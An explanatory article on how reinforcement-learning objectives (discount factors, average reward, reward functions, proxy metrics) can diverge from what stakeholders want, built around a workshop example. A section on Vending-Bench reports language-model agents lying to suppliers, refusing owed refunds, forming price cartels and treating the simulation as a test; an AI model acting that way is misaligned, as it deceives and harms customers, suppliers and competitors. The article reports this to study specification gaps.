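# When a reinforcement-learning objective differs from what stakeholders want: discounting, averaging and proxy metrics

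## What a reinforcement-learning objective is and where it can part from the goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns to act by trying actions and receiving numbers as feedback. Researchers have used it to play Go, chess and poker, to control data-centre cooling and to fine-tune language models. The designers decide what earns a high number, and the system searches for the behaviour that maximises some total or average of those numbers.

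That total or average is the training objective. Designers define it by choosing the rewards, a rule for weighting later rewards against sooner ones, and a rule for averaging over time, chance and cases. Any of these choices can make the best-scoring behaviour differ from what the designers, their employer or their customers would have picked.

### The basic terms, in a workshop

Textbooks call the learning system the agent and everything outside it the environment. At each time step, the agent observes the environment's state, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. The environment then moves to its next state. The usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the next state and reward depend only on the current state, the action and chance.

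A workshop has one bench, handles one order at a time and finishes whatever it starts. Customers always have both small and large orders waiting. A small order takes 5 days and pays 5, and a large order takes 10 days and pays 20. Each step is one day, and the state is the order on the bench and the days already spent on it. The reward is the order's payment on the day it is completed and 0 on every other day. The only choice is which size of order to start when the bench is free.

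This example restates the "printer and mail" problem in terms of orders. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning Near-Blackwell-Optimal Policies for Real-World Applications* (Schneckenreither, 2020) uses a version in which an agent chooses between a printer loop, which gives a reward of 5 every fifth step, and a mail loop, which gives 20 every tenth. Schneckenreither adapted the problem from Mahadevan, whose *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* tested learning methods on a grid world and a simulated robot.

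A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. It may involve chance, so the general notation is π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s. "Always take the small order" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin". Following a policy produces a trajectory, one complete record of states, actions and rewards:

s₀, a₀, R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, …

The return of a trajectory is its rewards added up, with or without discounting:

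G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step until the reward arrives. At γ = 1 all rewards count equally, and at γ = 0 only the next reward counts. In the workshop, a large order's pay comes later than a small order's, so it loses more weight. If γ is low, this difference is enough to reverse the choice between them.

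Since chance affects what happens, one policy can produce many trajectories. The expected return is the mean over all of them, each weighted by its probability:

J(π) = E[G], for trajectories that π produces

Some expected returns are easy to interpret. Without discounting, if a game gives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the probability of winning. If a maze gives a reward of −1 for every step until the exit, the expected return is the negative of the mean number of steps to the exit.

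Games and mazes are episodic tasks, meaning that each attempt ends and the next starts afresh. A continuing task has no natural end. Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, give robot locomotion and the control of a queue as examples, and the workshop is another. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, also count a task with resets as continuing if the rewards after a reset matter as much as the rewards before it. They find that such situations are common in real applications. Schneckenreither observes that business problems also differ from games in when rewards arrive. A game typically gives no reward until somebody wins or loses, while a firm books a profit or a cost at almost every decision.

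An endless task makes the plain sum useless. Always taking small orders earns an infinite amount in the end, and so does always taking large ones. Discounting with γ below 1 keeps the sum finite. The alternative is the average reward, the reward per step that a policy earns in the long run:

ρ(π) = the limit, as N grows, of (1/N) · E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N]

By this measure, small orders earn 1 a day and large orders earn 2 a day. Choosing between them by coin toss each time the bench is free earns an average of 12.5 per order and takes an average of 7.5 days per order, or about 1.67 a day. A half-finished order on the bench at the start doesn't change these figures, because the effect of any finite initial period on the average shrinks to zero in the limit.

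### An objective is a ranking of policies

Each of these formulas gives every policy a number, and so ranks them. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) defines an objective specification as anything that ranks all the policies in a given environment, with ties allowed. Two objectives with different formulas are equivalent in this sense if they produce the same ranking. An objective serves its stakeholders, the people affected by the result, if it ranks policies as they would.

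Subramani and colleagues require an objective to rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one. Training often stops short of the best policy, and ranking the lesser policies correctly gives a more useful signal along the way. The workshop's average reward does this. If p is the probability of taking a large order, the workshop earns an average of (1 + 3p)/(1 + p) a day. This rises steadily from 1 to 2 as p goes from 0 to 1, so any increase in p is an improvement, even if training stops before p reaches 1.

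The ranking depends on the environment as well as on the rewards. If large orders took 25 days instead of 10 and still paid 20, they would earn 0.8 a day, and small orders would rank first.

Stakeholders rarely have a complete ranking of behaviours in mind. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, by Abel, Dabney and colleagues, allows for this by treating a task as a set of acceptable behaviours, or as a partial ordering of behaviours or trajectories that leaves some pairs unranked. An objective that gives each policy a single number must place one policy above the other or score them equally, even where stakeholders have no view or disagree, so somebody should check which it does. Some rankings also cannot be produced by rewards that depend only on the latest step. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying objectives and found none that could both express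 nearly everything and be optimised easily with current techniques.

Ranking single outcomes correctly is not enough either. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives the example of a drive that can end in success, with a return of 10, in a crash, with −50, or with the car never leaving its parking space, with 0. These returns rank success above staying parked and staying parked above a crash, as any sensible person would. But a policy that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes once has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked. With these rewards, driving ranks higher whenever the crash rate is below one in six, whether or not the person who chose them had a level of acceptable risk in mind.

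### What scaling and shifting do to the ranking

Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant multiplies every expected return and every average reward by that constant, and the ranking stays as it was. The workshop can count in euros or in cents. (A negative constant turns the ranking upside down.)

Adding a constant to every reward can also change which behaviour is best. In an undiscounted episodic task, adding c to every reward adds c times the length of the episode to the return, so long trajectories gain more than short ones, or lose more if c is negative. In the maze with a reward of −1 per step, leaving after 5 steps returns −5 and wandering for 50 returns −50. Adding 2 to every reward changes these returns to 5 and 50, so wandering becomes the better choice. De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026), in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, note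 that if a large enough constant is subtracted, the best behaviour is to end the episode as fast as possible, and if a large enough one is added, the best behaviour is to avoid ending it. According to Knox, a shift is safe when all possible trajectories from any given state have the same length. Continuing tasks and tasks with a fixed number of steps meet this condition, but the usual episodic task, which ends at a goal or a failure, does not.

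The workshop can go wrong in this way if its designers train on one order at a time, so that an episode starts with a free bench and ends when the order is done. A small order then returns 5 and a large one 20. Suppose the designers subtract 4 a day for wages. The small order takes 5 days and returns 5 − 20 = −15, while the large one takes 10 days and returns 20 − 40 = −20, so small orders rank higher. (The two tie when the deduction is 3 a day.) In the continuing version, the same wages reduce the daily returns from 1 and 2 to −3 and −2, and large orders still rank higher. The episodic version errs because it stops counting wages when the order is finished, whereas a real workshop starts the next order the following morning and keeps paying the same wages.

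Even without wages, that version was right only by luck. It would still rank large orders higher if they took 25 days, because an undiscounted return of 20 is more than 5 however long it takes.

### From the goal to the reported score

Rewards are only one place where an objective can differ from the goal. Stakeholders first say what they want, often in vague terms. They then need an outcome measure, a quantity for judging the result, such as profit over three years. The designers write a training objective, which may have to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that replaces the outcome measure. The algorithm may maximise something other than the objective as written, and somebody then reports a score.

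| Link | How it can fail | In the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| From what stakeholders want to the outcome measure | The measure leaves out something they care about. | Three-year profit does not count the goodwill of regular customers whose small orders the workshop turns away. |
| From the outcome measure to the training objective | The rewards, the weighting of time or the averaging put the policies in a different order. | One order per episode, with wages of 4 a day, puts small orders first. |
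| From the training objective to what the algorithm in fact optimises | A shortcut or a setting in the software changes the quantity that the algorithm maximises. | The simulator restarts every 8 days, so a run of small orders earns 5 and a large order never pays. |
| From what the algorithm optimises to the reported score | The score measures something else again. | A count of finished orders gives small orders 6 a month and large orders 3. |

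Published research contains failures of the second link. Knox reports that, of nine reward functions checked from papers on autonomous driving, seven gave a higher return to a drive that went well until it crashed halfway than to a car that stayed safely parked. The rewards for progress outweighed the penalty for the crash. A completed drive may score higher still, so the best policy under those rewards does not necessarily crash. But a half-trained system that cannot yet finish a drive scores better by setting off and crashing than by staying parked.

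The third link can fail because of reward centring, a technique unrelated to the goal. It subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from every reward, which often speeds up learning. This doesn't change the ranking of policies in a continuing task, but it can change which policy is best in an episodic one, and the designers won't find the change in the reward function they wrote. De Asis and colleagues fix this by treating the end of an episode as an endless loop of zero-reward steps and continuing the subtraction there, so that all trajectories are effectively the same length.

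Researchers in deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, routinely train a policy on one objective and evaluate it on another. Zhang and Ross note that most of the field's successful algorithms train on a discounted objective, while the vast majority of benchmarks, including Atari games and the simulated robots of MuJoCo, score the trained policy without discounting. The undiscounted score may well be closer to what people want. But when that score is disappointing, we can't tell from it alone whether the algorithm optimized the discounted objective poorly, or optimized it well but that objective ranks policies differently.

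Stakeholders care about the objective gap, which is how much worse the trained policy does on the outcome measure than the best policy available. Over three years of 365 days, with no costs, a workshop trained to take only small orders earns 1,095. The best policy takes 109 large orders and one small order to fill the remaining five days, and earns 2,185, so the gap is 1,090. In general, part of such a gap is due to the objective itself and the rest is due to imperfect maximisation of it.

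## Stating what the stakeholders want before choosing a reward

A designer who starts with the reward function settles questions about the goal without asking anyone. For example, a reward of 20 on the day a large order is complete implies that only the owner's income matters and that a late delivery is as good as one on time. It is safer to ask the stakeholders about such questions first, in ordinary words and with numbers where possible, and then choose a reward.

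The stakeholders need to decide which outcomes distinguish success from failure, what period to consider, and whose gains and losses to include. They also need to decide which costs to subtract when calculating profit, how much risk to accept, and which limits they will not exceed for any gain.

The last of these applies only if orders can arrive late, so suppose customers collect small orders themselves, while a haulier delivers the large ones and is late for one in ten. A late delivery doesn't delay work at the bench, and the customer still pays the full 20. The owner might answer as follows.

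| What to settle | The owner's answer | What a different answer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Success and failure | An order counts when the workshop has finished it and the customer has paid. Work in progress counts for nothing. | If half-finished work counted at half its price, the last five days would go to a large order (10) instead of a small one (5). |
| Period | Three years, or 1,095 days | Over a single week, only a small order would earn anything. |
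| Whose gains and losses | The owner's, and those of customers who wait for a late delivery | Including the customers whom the workshop turns away would give a reason to take more small orders. |
| Costs to subtract | The 5 and the 20 are what remains after materials. Wages and rent are the same every day, so they do not affect the choice. | If only large orders needed overtime, their lead would shrink. |
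| Acceptable risk | The owner looks at the average over possible three-year periods. | An owner with a loan to repay might give up some average profit to avoid a bad year. |
| Limits | On average, no more than one order in twenty may be late, whatever the profit. | Without this limit, the workshop would take large orders almost all the time. |

The limit changes the best plan. The plan worth 2,185 takes large orders almost throughout, so about one order in ten is late. Under the limit, at most half of the orders can be large. One large and one small order together take 15 days and pay 25, so 1,095 days hold exactly 73 such pairs, worth 1,825. The limit therefore costs the owner 360 over three years. The owner should see this figure before training starts. If the owner would accept more late orders for another 360, the designers can put a price on late orders instead of a fixed limit.

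### Profit is already a summary

Somebody has to decide what counts toward a business's profit. If the payments of 5 and 20 were gross, and materials cost 1 for a small order and 13 for a large one, small orders would earn 0.8 a day and large ones 0.7. Large orders would then be better by revenue but worse by profit. Profit also leaves out what customers and competitors lose, unless those losses cost the firm money through refunds, lost sales or fines.

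*Vending-Bench 2*, a benchmark from the AI-agent testing company Andon Labs, illustrates how much this can leave out. A language model runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, finds suppliers and orders by email. The model is told to maximise its profits and bank balance, and that it will be judged only on its balance after one year. Unhappy customers can ask for refunds, which only lower the balance. In a version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and each gets its own score.

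Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports average balances over six runs of $14,428 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for xAI's Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. All three models lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context or its reasoning shows it made the number up. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts. Opus 5.5 also refused refunds to customers, Grok 4.7 refused them in most cases, and GPT-6 Sol sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

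Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. According to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, an earlier Andon Labs report, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had also formed cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, also from Andon Labs, describes a plan to turn a rival into a dependent wholesale customer.

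The goal in these runs came from a prompt rather than from training, so the runs are evidence of what capable agents may do with a goal that leaves things out, not of what reinforcement learning on a bank balance would produce. The prompt alone did not determine how the models behaved. GPT-6 Astra worked towards the same goal, never lied and earned the most, $15,515, while Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the simulation as a test and took customer complaints for exam questions, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) from the Chinese outlet 新智元, and a model that believes its customers are fictional may treat real ones differently.

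The operator of a real machine would presumably want the agent to pay the refunds it owes and make no agreements on prices. These are limits, like the workshop's limit on late orders, so selling more drinks should not make up for breaking them.

### Can a single reward carry the goal?

Richard Sutton called the assumption behind the use of rewards the reward hypothesis. It holds that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time.

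In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out when a reward can express a goal. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between gambles over histories, where a history is a finite record of what the agent observed and did. The reward must depend only on the latest step. The discount factor may also vary with that step but must stay between 0 and 1, so their definition covers discounted, average-reward and episodic objectives. Under these assumptions, there is a reward that ranks policies as the stakeholders do if and only if the stakeholders' preferences meet five conditions.

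Completeness means that, for any two gambles, the stakeholders either prefer one or are indifferent. Suppose the owner can't say whether 200 more units of profit would make up for losing the workshop's oldest customer. If the owner were indifferent, one more unit of profit would make them prefer the profit to keeping the customer. If they still can't say, their preferences are incomplete.

Transitivity rules out preferences that run in a circle. A group can violate it even if each member is consistent. Say three partners own the workshop and vote on what to prioritize. The first ranks profit highest, then punctuality, then short hours. The second ranks punctuality highest, then short hours, then profit. The third ranks short hours highest, then profit, then punctuality. The partners then vote two to one for profit over punctuality, for punctuality over short hours, and for short hours over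 profit, so no reward can reproduce the group's preferences.

Independence requires that if the owner prefers plan A to plan B, the owner also prefers a coin toss between A and any plan C to a coin toss between B and C. The lateness limit makes the owner's preferences violate this condition. The owner prefers equal numbers of small and large orders, which earns 1,825, to large orders throughout, which earns 2,185 but exceeds the limit. Now suppose each plan is paired with a plan of small orders only, which earns 1,095 and is never late, and a coin toss on the first morning decides which of the pair to follow. Both gambles stay within the limit on average. The gamble that includes large orders throughout earns an average of 1,640 and the other earns 1,460, so the owner now prefers the one with large orders throughout. Bowling and colleagues show the same reversal in an abstract example with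 two actions and four histories.

Continuity says that if A is better than B and B is better than C, there is some probability at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Take equal numbers of both sizes as A, small orders only as B and large orders throughout as C. Plan A is already at the limit, so any chance of C, however small, takes the gamble over it and makes it worse than B. Without that chance, the gamble is simply A, which is better than B. There is no break-even point between the two. (The example that Bowling and colleagues print for this failure contains a slip, since the outcome they call infeasible in fact respects the limit. Another outcome from the same example makes the argument work.)

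If a designer tries to enforce the limit by fining the agent for each late order, no size of fine makes the owner's preferred plan the only best policy. With a fine of x, a large order brings in 20 − 0.1x on average for ten days' work, and a small order brings in 5 for five days' work, so the two earn the same per day when x is 100. Below 100, the best policy takes as many large orders as it can and breaks the limit. Above 100, it takes only small orders and gives up 730 of the 1,825 that the owner could have had. At exactly 100, every mixture that keeps the bench busy scores the same, including the one that breaks the limit. Bowling and colleagues cite a more general result by Csaba Szepesvári, who showed that folding such limits into one reward does not generally work.

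These four conditions are the classical ones from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. Anyone whose preferences meet them has a utility u for every whole history. A designer can always construct a reward from u by rewarding each step with the change in utility it brings. But this reward may depend on the whole history so far.

The remaining condition, temporal γ-indifference, removes that dependence. If the same step t comes before two different histories, it may shrink the difference in their value by a factor γ(t), but it may not alter the comparison in any other way:

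u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

Suppose an owner wants large and small orders to alternate so that an apprentice practises both. This preference breaks the condition, because the owner prefers a small order after a large one and a large order after a small one, and no factor between 0 and 1 can reverse a preference. Adding the size of the last order to the state solves the problem, because the reward can then depend on it.

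The preferences also determine γ(t). A designer who picks a discount factor because it makes learning faster may therefore be changing the goal.

### Tasks without a reward, and discounts that vary

Abel and colleagues looked for tasks that no reward based only on the latest step can express. In one example, a robot on a grid may go in any direction as long as it never changes direction. If the state contains only the robot's position, no reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all others. Another example has two states and two actions, and the task is to choose a different action in each state. Any reward that makes both ways of doing this optimal also makes it optimal to choose the same action in both states.

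Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues studied small artificial environments, typically with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. More sets had one when the acceptable policies could differ in value, provided that each still had a higher value than every unacceptable policy. They also provide an algorithm that finds a reward for a given task or establishes that none exists. It runs in polynomial time, but it needs a finite environment and a full description of how that environment works, which designers of real systems seldom have.

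Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asks whether a rational goal must use the same discount factor at every step. In the paper's example, an agent walks along a cliff forever, on a high, middle or low path. It can jump down one path at a time but never climb back. Staying on the high path is worth 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. Pitis also assigns values to several routes that jump down at different times. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards that give the best routes their correct values make staying on the high path worth −30 and staying on the middle path −20, which reverses their order. If the three paths are the only states, the same reversal happens at every fixed discount factor below 1.

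Pitis starts from seven axioms. Four are a version of the classical conditions. The others say that actions which can never occur don't matter, that plans made before a step agree with preferences after it, and that what happens in the very distant future has a vanishing effect. These axioms lead to a utility of the form

U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)]

where Π is the policy from the next state s′ onwards. The discount Γ depends on the state and the action. It can even exceed 1 at some steps, which Bowling and colleagues do not allow, as long as discounting prevails in the long run. A dependence on the action is natural in the workshop if each order counts as one step instead of each day, since a large order then postpones everything after it by ten days and a small one by only five.

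A fixed discount factor can still be useful. Pitis proves that for any value from 0 up to but not including 1, some reward function preserves the best policy and its value. But the formula for this reward uses the value of the best policy, so a designer would already have to know much of the solution. The new reward may also rank the other policies in the wrong order, as in the cliff example, which matters whenever training doesn't reach the best policy.

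### Applying a function to the whole return

One response to these difficulties, proposed by Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, is to have rewards record what happens and a separate utility function turn the totals into a score. In the workshop, the rewards would add up to two totals, profit and late orders. The utility function would return the profit if the share of late orders is within the limit, and a very low number otherwise. Every policy still gets a single score, but because that score is calculated from the totals instead of by adding up separate judgements on each step, it can take the limit into account.

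The designer has to decide whether to apply the function u to the average of the totals or to each run separately:

u(E[G]) or E[u(G)]

The owner's limit applies on average, so u(E[G]) is the right objective. With 73 orders of each size, the expected number of late orders is 7.3, exactly one in twenty. But if the haulier's delays are independent, about 45% of three-year periods will have eight or more late orders. An owner who would lose a contract in any such period should use E[u(G)] instead, and take fewer large orders.

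Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a mining company that can carry on as usual or send most of its workers to explore for new deposits. If exploration fails, the company cannot deliver what it has promised to customers. Banning all breaches of contract may be too strict, since the managers might accept a breach for a large enough find. But counting only the contractual penalty leaves out the harm to the company's reputation. So if total output falls short, the utility function subtracts both the penalty and an estimate, h, of the reputational harm. Nobody knows h in advance, so Vamplew and colleagues propose training policies for many values of h in parallel and letting the managers, rather than the engineers, choose among the resulting behaviours.

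This flexibility makes learning harder. Standard methods learn the value of a state by adding the next reward to the value of the following state, which doesn't work when the utility function is curved or stepped. The agent may need to include its past rewards in the state, which makes the learning problem larger. Extra rewards that designers add to speed up learning can also change the best policy, even when they wouldn't in an ordinary problem. Vamplew and colleagues offer arguments and examples but no experiments of their own, so it is unclear how well this approach works for a goal like the mining company's.

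### Can people without training write a reward?

Stakeholders may find it easier to describe the result they want than to assign numbers to steps. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested this with 30 people recruited online, 21 of whom had never taken an AI course. The tasks involved a robot that moves a suitcase, blocks to stack, and a self-driving car that has to deliver a passenger and charge its battery.

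Half of the participants watched a video of a behaviour and tried to specify it both as a goal and as a reward. For the goal, they ticked the facts that should be true at the end. For the reward, they filled in a table of scores for taking particular actions while particular facts were true. The researchers then computed the best behaviour under each table and compared it with the video.

Only 18% of the goals were correct, against 47% of the rewards. The goals often included facts that were true only along the way, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it had put down by the end. People were describing a procedure, which the table of scores could express. When the videos also showed when each fact stopped being true, 73% of goals and 67% of rewards were correct, though only five people took part. In another variant, 15 people scored facts without reference to actions, and 67% of both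 goals and rewards were correct.

The other half of the original participants saw a finished specification and chose which of three videos matched it. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards, a difference too small to be meaningful in a group of 15.

However, writing rewards was more work than writing goals. Participants took about 1.8 times as long and rated the workload 12.7 on a scale from 0 to 20, compared with 9.4 for goals. Of those who wrote specifications, 87% found goals easier.

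Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Each task had only six or seven facts and involved no chance, so participants didn't have to weigh risks or averages. They also had a video of the right behaviour, which the workshop's owner doesn't have. The owner has to decide how many late orders are too many before anyone can check whether a reward expresses that limit.

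## Choosing a discount factor

The workshop's owner counts a payment in the third year the same as a payment next week. An agent that trains with a discount factor below 1 doesn't, and if the discounting is strong enough, it learns to take the wrong orders. (The calculations here leave out the limit on late orders, so the best policy is to take large orders almost throughout.)

### Where the workshop's best policy changes

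A small order pays on the fifth day, and the fifth reward has a weight of γ⁴. The next small order pays on the tenth day, with a weight of γ⁹, and so on. For a workshop that never closes, the discounted returns are

small orders only: 5γ⁴ + 5γ⁹ + 5γ¹⁴ + … = 5γ⁴/(1 − γ⁵)

large orders only: 20γ⁹ + 20γ¹⁹ + 20γ²⁹ + … = 20γ⁹/(1 − γ¹⁰)

Since 1 − γ¹⁰ equals (1 − γ⁵)(1 + γ⁵), the second sum is larger exactly when 4γ⁵ > 1 + γ⁵. This requires γ⁵ > 1/3, so γ must exceed 0.803. Below that value, small orders are the best policy under the training objective, although they earn half as much per day.

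Schneckenreither ran Q-learning on the same problem. Q-learning estimates, for each action in each state, the discounted return from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step it moves one estimate a little towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest estimate for the next state. Training stopped when no estimate had changed for 100,000 steps.

| γ | Estimate for a small order | Estimate for a large order | Policy found | Steps needed |
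|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.323 | 0.039 | small orders | 0.4 million |
| 0.8 | 3.046 | 3.011 | small orders | 0.5 million |
| 0.99 | 186.509 | 191.070 | large orders | 10.3 million |

The algorithm made no mistake at 0.5 or 0.8. Its estimates match the formulas, and small orders do have the higher discounted return. More training would not have reduced the loss of income, because the loss is a specification gap, the part of the objective gap that would remain even if training maximised its objective perfectly.

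The run at 0.99 found the right policy but needed about twenty times as many steps as the run at 0.8. Schneckenreither attributes the delay to the size of the values. An average reward of 2 a day contributes 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200 to the value of every state, and the estimates start at zero and rise in small increments. With small orders at γ = 0.8, the corresponding contribution is only 5.

### What a discount factor means in days and in money

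A discount factor applies to one step, so its meaning depends on how long a step is. Suppose the workshop's designers keep γ at 0.99 but let the agent act every hour instead of every day, with work going on around the clock. A small order now takes 120 steps. Since 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.299 is less than 1/3, taking small orders becomes the best policy, even though the workshop and the rewards haven't changed. To keep the old preference, the designers would have to use the 24th root of 0.99, about 0.99958, as the hourly discount factor.

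Knox suggests calculating how long it takes for a reward to fall to 10% of its weight. This takes ln 0.1/ln γ steps, or roughly 2.3/(1 − γ) when γ is close to 1. Autonomous driving software often makes a decision every 100 milliseconds. At that rate, a reward falls to 10% of its weight after 2.2 seconds at γ = 0.9, 23 seconds at 0.99 and nearly four minutes at 0.999. At 0.99, a crash one minute away keeps about 0.2% of its weight, so the agent has almost no reason to avoid it until the crash is closer.

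When the reward is money, the discount factor also implies an interest rate. If a step is a day, a payment a year from now has a weight of γ³⁶⁵, so the yearly rate i satisfies 1 + i = 1/γ³⁶⁵. At γ = 0.99, the rate is about 3,800% a year. A firm whose capital costs 10% a year should use γ = 0.99974.

The workshop can still choose correctly between orders at a discount rate of 3,800%, because the two payments are only days apart. Decisions that take longer to pay off need a higher γ. Suppose the workshop can close for 30 days to install a free machine, after which every large order pays 25 instead of 20. Over three years, this raises the owner's best possible profit from 2,185 to 2,655. But the closure multiplies the discounted return by γ³⁰ and the machine multiplies it by 1.25, so installing the machine raises that return only if 1.25γ³⁰ exceeds 1, which requires γ above 0.9926.

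| γ per day | Time until 10% of the weight is left | Implied interest per year | Orders | Installs the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 days | beyond any real rate | small | no |
| 0.99 | 229 days | about 3,800% | large | no |
| 0.999 | 6.3 years | 44% | large | yes |
| 0.99974 | 24 years | 10% | large | yes |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent would turn down an investment that recovers its cost within 120 days of reopening. A designer who tested the agent only on its choice of orders would miss this and conclude that 0.99 was high enough.

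### When discounting is part of the goal

Sometimes stakeholders do want to discount. If the owner borrows at 10% a year, or could earn 10% elsewhere, a later payment is worth less, and a daily discount factor of 0.99974 fits the goal better than a factor of 1.

A constant chance that everything ends is another good reason to discount. In the lecture notes *Objectives*, Van Roy (2025) considers an agent that survives each step with probability γ. A reward t steps later counts only if the agent survives to receive it, which has probability γᵗ. The average undiscounted total over possible lifespans therefore equals the discounted return, and the mean lifespan is 1/(1 − γ) steps. On this reading, γ = 0.99 suits a workshop that has a 1% chance of closing for good each day and so lasts 100 days on average. A workshop with a daily chance of closing above about 20% would do better to take small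 orders, since it could seldom finish a large one.

When both reasons for discounting apply, their discount factors multiply. If the owner's capital costs 10% a year and the workshop has a 5% chance of closing in any year, the yearly discount factor is 0.95/1.1 = 0.864, or 0.99960 a day.

Neither reason justifies a constant discount factor when the end date is known. With five days left, an agent that doesn't know the date will start another large order and never be paid for it, instead of taking the small order that comes last in the owner's best plan. Adding the number of remaining days to the state helps, but lowering γ doesn't, because it makes the agent more impatient on every day, including the first.

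In other cases there is no natural discount factor. Van Roy's example is an internet switch that may take a hundred million actions a second and should perform well for years. Even γ = 0.999999 would reduce the weight on a reward to 10% in 0.023 seconds. Van Roy suggests that γ should be very close to 1 here and that, since no particular value stands out, one may as well take the limit as γ approaches 1, which gives the average reward.

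### How close to 1 is close enough?

Raising γ until the best policy stops changing works in the workshop, where the best policy changes only once, but not in general. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork where the left branch gives an immediate reward of 10 and the right branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch's discounted return is 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range, the agent goes left because it discounts the 50 too heavily, and above it, because the later loss offsets too much of the 50.

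The best policy can change arbitrarily many times as the discount factor increases. In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) prove that for any even number of distinct discount factors between 0 and 1, there is a decision problem with only two policies whose best policy changes at exactly those values. So a policy that is best at 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 may not be best at 0.999.

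If there are finitely many states and actions, there are also finitely many policies that always choose the same action in the same state, and their ranking stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. Each such policy's discounted return from a given state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the returns of two policies are either equal for every γ or equal at only finitely many values. With finitely many policies, there is therefore a last value of γ at which the returns of any two cross. A policy that is best for every discount factor close enough to 1 is called Blackwell-optimal, after David Blackwell, who proved in 1962 that one always exists. It also has the highest possible average reward.

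Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the point above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. It is 0.803 in the workshop and 0.9926 with the machine, so one rarely used option can raise it a lot. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) also notes that a few states can be enough to make it very high.

They distinguish the Blackwell discount factor from the γ above which a policy is always among the best, because another policy may still tie with it at a higher γ. In their example, action A is always worth 1, action B is worth 6γ − 8γ² and action C is worth 8γ/3 − 16γ²/9. A is among the best choices at every γ from 0.5 upwards. But C is also worth exactly 1 at γ = 0.75, so a program that solves the problem at 0.75 may return C, which is not Blackwell-optimal. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 0.75, not 0.5.

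For problems with rational numbers, Grand-Clément and Petrik also calculate a value of γ that is certainly high enough. Let S be the number of states, m a common denominator of all rewards and transition probabilities, and r the largest reward in absolute value after multiplication by m. Then the Blackwell discount factor is below 1 − η, where

η = 1/(2 · N^(N/2+2) · (L + 1)^N), with N = 2S − 1 and L = 2S · r · m^(2S) · 4^S

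The proof treats the crossing points as roots of a polynomial that also has a root at 1, and uses a known lower bound on the distance between two roots.

The original workshop has 14 states: the free bench, four stages of a small order and nine of a large one. With m = 1 and r = 20, L is about 1.5 × 10¹¹ and η is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁵. The formula gives a discount factor with 324 nines after the decimal point, although anything above 0.803 would be enough. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which carries about 16 significant digits, would round it to 1.

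The result matters in theory because it needs no assumptions about how the states connect, and because exact methods can still solve the resulting problem in polynomial time. Grand-Clément and Petrik expect that tighter bounds are possible for particular problems. But the formula requires the exact transition probabilities, and someone who has those for a small problem can usually compute the best average reward directly. In practice, most designers can instead list the important decisions whose effects take longest to appear, such as the one about the machine, and check that γ is high enough for each.

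### A loop that seems to defeat every discount factor

*Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) argues that raising the discount factor γ can fail altogether. Its example has two states and an exit. In state 1, the agent can stay or move to state 2, and either action gives a reward of −1. In state 2, it can exit permanently for a reward of −1 or return to state 1 for a reward equal to γ.

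Each trip around the loop earns −1 and then γ, which is a net loss, so looping forever loses an unlimited amount. Leaving costs only 2 in total. Starting from state 1, however, the discounted return of looping forever is

(−1 + γ · γ)/(1 − γ²) = −1

and the discounted return of leaving is −1 − γ, which is lower. An agent that maximises the discounted return therefore loops forever at any γ between 0 and 1. Yin and colleagues conclude that the problem persists however close γ is to 1.

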